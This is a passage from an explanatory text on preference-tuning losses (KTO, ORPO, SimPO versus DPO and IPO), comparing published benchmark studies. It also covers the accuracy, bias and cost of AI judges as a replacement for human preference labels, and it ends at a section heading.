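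Each training example for DPO and IPO needs two responses to the same prompt. In *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), each example is a prompt with one response, labelled good or bad. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

The response's score is r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and z is the reference point. With equal weights on good and bad examples, the loss is

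- 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good response
- 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad response

The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Sampling new responses to measure it would be slow, so the training program pairs each prompt with the response to another prompt in the same batch and averages the log-ratios, replacing a negative average with zero. If the policy makes good responses more probable through a crude change that also makes unrelated responses more probable, z rises along with the good responses' log-ratio r, and the loss hardly improves.

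DPO updates the policy most strongly on pairs whose labels most contradict the policy's ranking, including mislabelled pairs. KTO's loss for a single response stays between 0 and 1 and flattens out when r is far from z in either direction, so an example whose label strongly contradicts the policy has little effect. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but KTO can also fail to learn from correct labels on difficult examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when labels contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when noise and contradictions are common.

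In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The most striking result was on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback solved 39.0% after SFT, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. KTO also beat DPO by 8.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but by less than a point on tests of factual knowledge and coding.

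These runs split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. This is a crude conversion, because the chosen response may only be the less bad of the two. To check that KTO did not depend on the pairing, the team kept just one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, which removed 72% of the training data. The KTO model's responses won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own good responses, and the DPO model's won 60.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO works without pairs than that it is better than DPO.

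### When KTO saves labelling money

KTO saves the most when the labels already exist. A company whose chatbot has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may have thousands of rated responses, each to a different prompt. DPO cannot use them directly, because no prompt has two responses to compare. The company would have to generate second responses and pay someone to judge the pairs, whereas KTO can train on the existing ratings.

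Such logs often have unequal numbers of good and bad examples, and KTO has weights to correct for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good examples be between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 500 good examples and 5,000 bad ones, each good example would get 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. In one test they discarded 90% of the good examples, kept all the bad ones, and still got a better model than DPO produced from the full set of pairs.

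Free labels can have other faults. Users who rate answers may differ from those who don't, and a thumbs-down may mean the answer was wrong, it was too long or the user disliked a correct refusal. KTO's tolerance of noise helps with scattered errors but not with consistent bias.

If a team has to buy every label, KTO probably saves little. An annotator has to read both responses whether comparing them or marking each separately, and marking them separately also requires deciding what counts as good enough, a standard that may vary between annotators. KTO could be cheaper where reading a second long response would take most of the annotator's time. A team that already has pairs saves nothing on labels by splitting them.

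KTO is a poor fit for the hospital building a model for a rare disease. The hospital has few responses to learn from, so it needs as much information as possible from each one, and it can ask its doctors to label them carefully. Ethayarajh and colleagues favour DPO when comparisons are clean and consistent.

### ORPO and SimPO: training without a reference model

ORPO and SimPO, both from 2024, need preference pairs but no reference model. ORPO also removes the separate SFT stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, give its loss as

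−log π(chosen) − λ log σ( log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)] )

where the odds of a response with probability p are p / (1 − p). The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The second favours a larger gap between the two responses, and λ sets its weight. If the chosen response had a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.2, the odds would be 1 and 0.25, a ratio of 4. Since σ(log 4) is 0.8, the second term would be 0.22λ.

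ORPO's SFT term directly opposes likelihood displacement. This term is 38 for policy A and 43 for policy B, and the second term is below 0.05λ for both, so policy A has a much lower loss. However, ORPO needs better data than DPO because it trains the model to imitate the chosen response, while DPO only needs that response to be better than the rejected one. Pairs in which both responses are poor can therefore still be useful for DPO but may be harmful for ORPO.

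SimPO changes the score instead. It uses the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount, γ:

−log σ( (β / length of chosen) · log π(chosen) − (β / length of rejected) · log π(rejected) − γ )

DPO's score is a sum over tokens, so the score of a longer response has more room to rise or fall, and DPO can encourage longer responses. Dividing by length, as SimPO does, removes this effect but can also reverse the order of a pair. Under policy A, the chosen response has the higher total, −38 against −41. If it had 20 tokens and the rejected response had 25, the averages would be −1.90 and −1.64, and the pair would be wrongly ranked under SimPO.

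The table gives all five losses for the two policies, assuming that both responses have 40 tokens and that β = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. KTO's reference point is zero, and its loss is averaged over the two responses.

| Method | Loss for policy A | Loss for policy B | Data needed | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.40 | Pairs | Yes |
| IPO | 0 | 4 | Pairs | Yes |
| KTO | 0.44 | 0.42 | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes |
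| ORPO | 38.0 | 43.0 | Pairs with chosen responses worth imitating | No |
| SimPO | 0.969 | 0.966 | Pairs | No |

Only IPO and ORPO have a lower loss for policy A than for policy B. KTO does penalise policy B for lowering the chosen response's probability, but the larger fall in the rejected response's probability outweighs this penalty.

ORPO and SimPO do not use a reference model. With a fixed dataset, this saves little memory compared with DPO, which can use stored reference log-probabilities, so the only saving is the work of computing and storing them. The saving is more useful when the responses change during training, because DPO's reference model then has to score each new one.

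### Li's comparison of 20 variants

Each of these methods did well in its original experiments, but those experiments used different models, datasets and software. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 training methods in one codebase and compared a selection of them under the same conditions. The roughly 240 training runs took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705.

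Li started with four sizes of Qwen 2.5 that were already trained to follow instructions. The training problems came from GSM8K, and the main measure was accuracy on its 1,319 test problems. The preference pairs were made from the model's own solutions, while SFT used the benchmark's correct solutions. Li also included SGRPO, a version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
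|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The ranking of the methods changes with model size. SimPO is the worst method in the table at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters, where SFT drops to last place. The 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li repeated three of the methods at 3B with LoRA and got almost the same results as with full training, so LoRA probably did not cause the reversal.

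Reinforcement learning with SGRPO gave the best result at 1.5B, 8.9 points above DPO, but used 2.8 GPU-hours against DPO's 0.33. At 0.5B it used far more compute than DPO and did slightly worse, perhaps because a model that small rarely produces a correct solution to learn from. The choice of loss made a large difference within reinforcement learning. GSPO, which works on whole responses instead of tokens, reached 39.6% at 1.5B, while CISPO collapsed to 5.2%. SGRPO's strong result fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that fresh responses help, but mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because the answers are easy to check.

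For the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. Testing 19 variants at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. No variant beat DPO by this standard. ORPO came closest, with 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO (p = 0.013). IPO was 2.6 points ahead of DPO and KTO 0.7 points ahead. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

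Li also tested the 1.5B models on other tasks. The gap between the best and worst methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and 0.47 on average over three tests of general reasoning. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point, compared with about 50 for model size, and advises developers to use plain DPO in most cases.

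### How much the null result can bear

Five runs per variant are too few to show that the variants are equivalent. Li states that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations requires about 26 runs per method, even without correcting for multiple tests. Given the spread in the ORPO and DPO runs, ORPO would have needed to lead by about six points to pass the corrected threshold, so the test could have missed a real gain of four points, which would matter to most developers.

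The spread is uncertain because of a software fault that Li found and reported. A component of PyTorch, the software library used in the experiments, did not use the random seed when ordering the training data, so runs that were meant to differ were identical. Li fixed the fault and repeated the main comparison at 1.5B with three seeds, where DPO's standard deviation was 0.61 points, compared with 2.27 in the experiment with 20 variants. Twelve of the 20 variants also ended training with the same loss for all five seeds, a sign of the same fault, yet Li reports differing accuracies for every variant. The significance tests depend on these spreads, so they are hard to interpret.

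The repeated runs give some evidence for a real difference, as all three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs by at least 2.4 points. At 7B, however, DPO was 2.5 points ahead of IPO. Li did not repeat the 7B runs after fixing the fault, so each of those scores amounts to a single run. The results are at least as consistent with small differences that change direction with model size as with no differences.

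SimPO's poor result probably reflects its settings more than the method. Li used β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, but DPO multiplies β by a sum over all the tokens, whereas SimPO multiplies it by an average. With γ = 0.5, the chosen response reaches SimPO's target only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected response's, making its tokens typically about 150 times as probable. Two plausible solutions to a school mathematics problem will almost never differ that much.

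SimPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ(γ − β × lead), where the lead is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's. At these settings, the value falls only from 0.62 with no lead to 0.60 with a lead of 1. Well-ranked and badly ranked pairs therefore get almost the same weight, whereas Rafailov and colleagues found that weighting them differently was necessary to keep text from degenerating. Li says that the 20 variants ran with their published default settings, but a SimPO run with a much larger β would be a fairer test.

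SimPO's first place at 7B is also based on a small lead that depends on how answers are marked. In the main scores, which count an answer only if it appears in the required format, SimPO beats DPO by two points, or 26 of the 1,319 problems. When Li accepted answers in other formats, SimPO scored 81.0%, behind DPO at 85.0% and also behind IPO and KTO.

Answer format affects the 3B results even more. The starting model scored 10.7% with strict marking and 62.9% with flexible marking. In the original runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, and DPO's flexible score was 42.9%. So training made the 3B model much worse under flexible marking, and much of the apparent gain from 3B to 7B, which Li attributes to scale, comes from answers being in the expected format.

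The similar scores on other tasks are weak evidence that the choice of loss doesn't matter there. After training on GSM8K, every 1.5B model was within 0.3 points of the starting model's average on the general reasoning tests. Training on school mathematics barely changed those abilities, so the losses had little chance to produce different results. Comparing losses for politeness, safety or medical advice requires preference pairs on those subjects.

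### Summaries, dialogue and safety

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested 17 methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on the helpfulness and harmlessness of an assistant's responses. Their policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Unlike Li, they tuned each method separately, trying three values for each of three settings, and used more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. They did not test ORPO or SimPO.

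These are win rates against the SFT model, with a 7-billion-parameter model as judge:

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

DPO and IPO tie on summaries but are 18 points apart on the assistant task. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, which gives it an advantage over the usual version with a fixed dataset, so the comparison does not isolate the loss function. They also put the judge's accuracy at only 70%.

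KTO trails DPO by 10 to 12 points here, whereas it led by 13.5 points on GSM8K in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments. Learning rates may explain part of the conflict. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, and recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for an 8-billion-parameter model. Spangher and colleagues tried values up to 10⁻⁵, but Li used 10⁻⁶ for every method, and a shared learning rate can favour whichever method it suits.

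Karouzos and colleagues studied what happens when the preference labels cover one subject and users' questions cover another, which is common for teams that rely on public data. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In the summarisation test, the human preference labels covered Reddit posts, but the models had to summarise news articles. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the Llama model's news summaries to the reference summaries.

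| Method | Reddit data only | SFT on Reddit and news, preferences from Reddit | Machine-made news data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 38.3% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

With Reddit data alone, the choice of method changes the win rate by more than 20 points. KTO does much better than DPO and ORPO, and GRPO does best. Adding news articles to the SFT stage raises DPO's win rate by 30 points, making it the best method. With synthetic news data, in which a larger model's summary is the chosen response and the original summary is the rejected one, all five methods are within five points of each other and SFT alone does best. The synthetic data also made the models' outputs less varied, which win rates do not measure.

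The methods also differed on safety. Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo on labels about cybercrime and tested it on prompts about violence and physical harm. After SFT and preference training on the cybercrime data, 61.6% of the KTO model's responses passed an automatic safety check, compared with 41.9% for ORPO and 48.2% for the untrained model. ORPO's low score may come from its SFT term, which trains the model to imitate chosen responses. A chosen response in this dataset is only the safer of the two, so imitating it could teach the model to answer requests it should refuse.

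These results show that the choice of loss can change scores by more than about one point. IPO, KTO and ORPO each do well in one study and badly in another, so the results do not give a stable ranking. Data from the right subject helped more reliably than any change of loss. Similarly, Ivison and colleagues gained more from better preference pairs than from using PPO.

### Variants on smaller training sets

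None of these comparisons varied the number of preference pairs. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) varied it in *Insights into Alignment*, an early study of DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, a variant that drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after SFT and trained it on subsets of the 63,000 pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. All four methods scored highest on MT-Bench, the chat benchmark, with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs.

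Saeidi and colleagues suggest that SFT had already produced most of the improvement. Another possible explanation is the number of training steps. At a fixed number of passes, a larger dataset means more updates, which may move the policy too far from its starting point. If so, a large dataset with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have done as well as the small one. MT-Bench is also small, with 160 questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10, and the differences in score between methods can be slight. When the team started from a model already trained to follow instructions, IPO scored 7.60, DPO and KTO both scored 7.51, and SFT alone scored 7.47.

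A team that can afford to label only a few thousand pairs could start with DPO and compare several learning rates and subset sizes on held-out prompts from its own users. If the margins on the training pairs keep growing while the responses get worse, IPO is an easy next step because it uses the same data and needs only a small change to the code. A team with thumbs-up logs and no pairs has a stronger reason to begin with KTO, and should tune KTO's learning rate separately instead of copying DPO's.

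## Replacing human labels with AI feedback

None of the losses compared so far depends on who labelled the data, so a team can change the labeller without changing its training method. According to Lambert, a human preference label costs about a dollar or more in 2026, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. With $3,000, a team could buy about 3,000 human labels or more than 300,000 AI labels. It is harder to establish whether a model learns the same things from AI labels as from human ones.

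### How a judge model labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google. The judge model's prompt starts with an instruction, such as to say which of two summaries is better. It may then give worked examples before presenting the original text and the two summaries. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the next token should be "1" or "2". The labelling program reads the probabilities the model gives these two tokens and rescales them to add up to one. In a longer version, the model first writes an explanation, which the program adds to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

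The program then swaps the summaries and repeats the process to reduce position bias. Suppose the judge gives summary A 80% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average, 60%, is a soft label, whereas a hard label records only that the judge preferred A.

When the responses in each pair were shown in both orders, the largest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. If a judge favours the second position with equal confidence both times, averaging its preferences gives each response 50%, so the soft label correctly carries no information about which is better, whereas a hard label would still require choosing a winner.

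A reward model trained on soft labels minimises

−p log σ(gap) − (1 − p) log σ(−gap)

where p is the soft label for A and the gap is A's score minus B's. With p = 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41. A hard label sets p to 1, and then a larger gap always lowers the loss. Single human labels cause the same problem in DPO. Soft labels avoid it, but they are only accurate if p is close to the share of people who would choose A. A judge may, for example, be overconfident about answers from its own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a correction that recalibrates a judge's probabilities for groups of answers like these.

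Lee and colleagues tested their judge on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task that people had already labelled. The table gives results for summaries.

| Judge and prompt | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Largest model, one-line instruction | 76.1% |
| Largest model, detailed instruction and explanation first | 78.0% |
| Same, averaged over 16 randomly sampled explanations | 72.8% to 76.2% |
| Largest model, detailed instruction and eight examples | 69.8% |
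| Middle-sized model, best prompt | 73.8% |
| Smallest model, best prompt | 62.7% |

Repeated votes made the labels worse, perhaps because random sampling produces poorer explanations. Lambert cites other work in which repeated sampling improved judgements, so repeated voting is worth testing on a few human-labelled pairs.

The AI labeller's 78% agreement with human labels is slightly above the 73% to 77% rate at which human labellers of this dataset agreed with one another. But the test on summaries kept only pairs about which the human labeller was highly confident, and these are presumably easier.

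Examples in the prompt can also bias a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected single answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in its prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted answers 20 to 30 points more often than people did. An equal skew towards rejections had almost no effect. A team that used mostly acceptances as examples when collecting labels for KTO could therefore get many bad answers marked as good.

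### Three uses for the judgements

Standard RLAIF uses the classic pipeline but trains the reward model on AI labels. The AI judge labels each pair only once, so even a large judge can be affordable.

Lee and colleagues also tested a direct form, d-RLAIF, in which the judge scores every new response from 1 to 10, so there is no reward model to become outdated. The method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and rescales the result to a range from −1 to 1. For example, probabilities of 20% for a score of 6, 50% for 7 and 30% for 8 give an average of 7.1 before rescaling. When both methods used the same small judge, human raters preferred d-RLAIF's summaries to those of standard RLAIF in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after a correction for length.

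Direct scoring needs many more judgements than labelling pairs. The standard training run made eight passes over roughly 117,000 Reddit posts, so it had more than 900,000 responses to score, whereas labelling the whole dataset of 92,000 pairs in both orders takes about 184,000 judgements. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 as the direct judge to save computing power.

A judge that is good at choosing between two responses may not be good at scoring each one. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. More recent training recipes give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Lambert reports that rubrics have improved scientific reasoning and factuality.

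The third use of AI feedback is to build a dataset for DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tülu 3 did this. Several strong models answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The scoring cost about $10,000, or just under four cents per prompt.

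### AI labels against human labels

Anthropic's 2022 paper introduced RLAIF but did not directly compare AI labels with human ones. Lee and colleagues compared the two on summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. For each task they trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2, and used each to train a policy based on the smallest PaLM 2. Three human raters then evaluated the results for each prompt.

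| Measure | RLAIF | RLHF | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against SFT | 71% | 73% | – |
| Same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful answers: win rate against SFT | 63% | 64% | – |
| Same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Share of answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers, neither significantly different from a tie. Both methods produced summaries more than a fifth longer than the SFT model's, so correcting for length roughly halves their advantage over SFT on that task, but it hardly changes the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF.

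The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human labels less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks. Their accuracy was 74.2% versus 79.3% for summaries, and 69.7% versus 72.1% for harmlessness, even though RLAIF clearly performed better on harmlessness. Agreement with human labels therefore doesn't fully predict how useful a set of labels will be, and a small trial run of the whole training process is a better test.

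Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, more than ten times as much. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling. Their experiment also compared similar numbers of AI and human labels, whereas *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two at equal cost.

Combining human and AI labels did not help. A policy trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant.

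### A better labeller or a better teacher?

The labeller in the main Google experiment was much larger than the policy, so some of the gain may have come from passing a strong model's knowledge to a weak one. Having the strong model write demonstrations is an easier way to do that.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this alternative in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noticed that popular recipes used demonstrations from GPT-3.5 but preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. So they compared two ways of training several open models on the same fixed set of prompts. One used SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The other used SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the rest.

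AI feedback improved most of the models by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations as well as the labels, the preference stage added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. The preference stage's small effect is surprising because the labeller was also the evaluator, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

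Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Labels on pairs of the student's responses can identify the better one in each pair, but hardly any pairs contain a response as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher works better than preference training. Preference training could work better if the student already produced some responses above the 80th percentile.

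The experiment used DPO on a fixed dataset, which Lanchantin and colleagues later found to be much weaker than training on fresh responses, so its result is stronger evidence against that method than against RLAIF in general. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim similarly and do not extend it to human labels. For a language model, unlike a person, a label can cost more than a demonstration, because the model has to read two responses to produce it.

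The Google study had already provided part of a reply. In its d-RLAIF experiment on helpfulness, the same model served as the judge and the starting policy, with no stronger model involved, yet raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

Geng and colleagues removed strong models from a version of UltraFeedback, so that the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. A test of style helped explain the mechanism. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which normally wrote about six bold headings per answer, on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. SFT on the chosen answers reduced its average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81, far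 above either example, because the model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers.

Preference training can therefore do more than imitate a better teacher. But the same study gives reason to doubt that a judge is worth paying for. Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs, without a judge, matched Tülu 3 on average over 11 benchmarks. For general skills, a team might try strong demonstrations and pairs of this kind before buying any labels. Model size is less likely to indicate which response has a particular tone or follows a hospital's treatment rules.

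### Why more AI labels do not remove a bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. Noise means errors that vary from label to label and tend to cancel out, and bias means errors in the same direction.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer a short answer to a padded one, but a judge picks the short answer only 30% of the time. A team wants to estimate the 60% from n independent labels. The expected squared error is

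- 0.24 / n with human labels
- 0.09 + 0.21 / n with AI labels

The 0.09 is the square of the 30-point bias, and buying more AI labels does not reduce it. Three human labels give an expected error of 0.08, which is lower than any number of AI labels can reach. A policy trained on the AI labels would learn to pad its answers, and would do so more reliably with more labels.

A smaller bias would make AI labels more attractive. If the judge picked the short answer 55% of the time, the constant term would be 0.0025, and a team would need 96 human labels for this one kind of pair to match an unlimited supply of AI labels. At a hundredth of the price, the AI labels would be a much better buy for most small teams. The choice depends on the size of the bias, which a team cannot measure without some human labels.

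Human labels have biases too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers and for wrong answers that sound confident. Using several judge models only partly remedies bias. *CARE* (2026) argues that factors such as length and formality can affect all the judges in the same way, so their errors don't cancel out when their votes are combined.

Adding a few human labels to the dataset dilutes the bias without removing it. If people supplied a fifth of the labels in the first example, the combined share for the short answer would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%, or 36%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias instead. The judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, and the DPO loss becomes

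loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the human-labelled pairs using the judge's labels − loss on the same pairs using the human labels)

The bracketed term estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss. In the example, the judge's estimate is 30 percentage points too low on the shared pairs, so adding 30 points to its estimate of 30% gives 60%. The full method also reweights the pairs if the two sets of responses came from different models.

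Xia and colleagues tested the correction on summaries, using a judge deliberately biased towards length that agreed with the target labels only 63% of the time. With target labels for 20% of the data, DPO on the plain mixture won 71.8% of comparisons with reference summaries, the corrected version won 74.6%, and DPO on target labels alone won 81.6%. The correction closed less than a third of the gap between the plain mixture and target labels alone. With target labels for 5% of the data, it gained 2.4 points according to one evaluator and 0.4 according to another. The target labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5 as a stand-in for people, so the method still needs to be tested with human labels.

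### Which people the judge agrees with

Agreement rates do not distinguish noise from bias. Suppose two labellers each match the majority view on 80% of pairs, but one makes mistakes at random and the other makes them whenever the better answer is shorter. The second labeller's mistakes would do far more damage in training.

On simple agreement, strong AI judges now do about as well as experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several judge models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between experts. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the experts only on soundness, the criterion on which the experts agreed least with one another.

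*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, while the experts agreed with one another on 58%. This does not mean the judge was better than the experts. If all the pairs were equally hard, 58% agreement would imply that each expert picked the majority view about 70% of the time, so a judge that always picked the majority view would agree with individual experts about 70% of the time. The judge's 68% was close to that maximum, but the study had only ten pairs.

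The results also depend on who supplies the reference labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) used summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. The same judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', and a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the source article. The judge may therefore have been a better labeller than the crowdworkers, who are cheaper than experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges agreed with experts more than crowdworkers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. The exception was fluency, where the judges gave much lower scores than the experts and the agreement between them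 was negative, meaning worse than chance.

Combining several people's ratings into one label can hide their disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested AI judges on descriptions of computer code and found that, when the human raters disagreed, combined labels often made the judges appear to match or surpass people.

This is a risk for the hospital with few doctors to label its data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. But in one study, a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The hospital should compare a judge with the majority view of its doctors on its own cases, and check whether the disagreements have a common cause. Lambert thinks most teams do not need to train their own judge,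 except for tasks that depend on a lot of private information, which may well include the hospital's.

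## Human and machine-made data at the same cost

Lee and colleagues compared similar numbers of human and AI labels, but a team with a fixed budget can afford far more AI labels than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues therefore matched human and machine-made data by cost. Machine-made data gave better results at every budget where they tested both, although the datasets also differed in ways other than their labels.

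### What a label costs

Lambert puts the price of a human label at $1 to more than $10, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Much of the variation in human prices comes from reading time. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people checked short TikTok comments for hate speech at 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

Comparing two chatbot responses takes longer. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair, and each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used hard questions with long answers, a simple comparison took 419 seconds. That would cost about $2.30 at $20 an hour, or about $17 at $150 an hour for a doctor's time. At the doctor's rate, a hospital with $500 could afford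 fewer than 30 comparisons.

These figures cover little more than the annotators' time. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that they paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 conversations in which the workers tried to provoke harmful responses from a model. They estimate that engineers' time and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

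Buying from a commercial vendor adds overheads, because the buyer and vendor must first agree on detailed instructions and the buyer should expect to discard much of the early data. Lambert's example of a small contract lasts six weeks and is worth about $500,000. If a third of the labels are unusable, each usable label costs 50% more.

Careful quality control also multiplies the price. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently judged each pair and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Annotators for scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed work experience as software engineers. If each judgement cost $1.30, a pair would cost $3.90 to $6.50, not including the cost of pairs that the team discarded because the annotators disagreed too much.

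### Labels usually cost more than training

Fine-tuning a small model is now cheap. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. (The paper gives the cost per example as $0.00001, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is about $0.0002.) At the prices they cite, human labels for the same examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000, and AI labels $10 to $100. A hundred trial runs would cost about $175, far less than the human labels but more than the AI labels.

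Large developers may also spend more on labels than on the final training run. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the final training runs for that year's leading models. Their estimate excludes the computing power used for experiments, which can be much greater than that used for the final run.

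They also give a smaller example, SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Its training used $360 of computing power and 600 annotated examples, which they value at $60,000, assuming an expert price of $100 each. Even at $1.30 each, the examples would have cost $780, more than twice the computing bill.

Reinforcement learning with AI labels is the most likely exception, because the training may cost more than the labels. One PPO run by Ivison and colleagues took three days on 256 chips, or more than 18,000 chip-hours. Even at $1 per chip-hour, it would cost more than the roughly $10,000 spent on using GPT-4o to score Tülu 3's preference data.

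### How the equal-cost experiment worked

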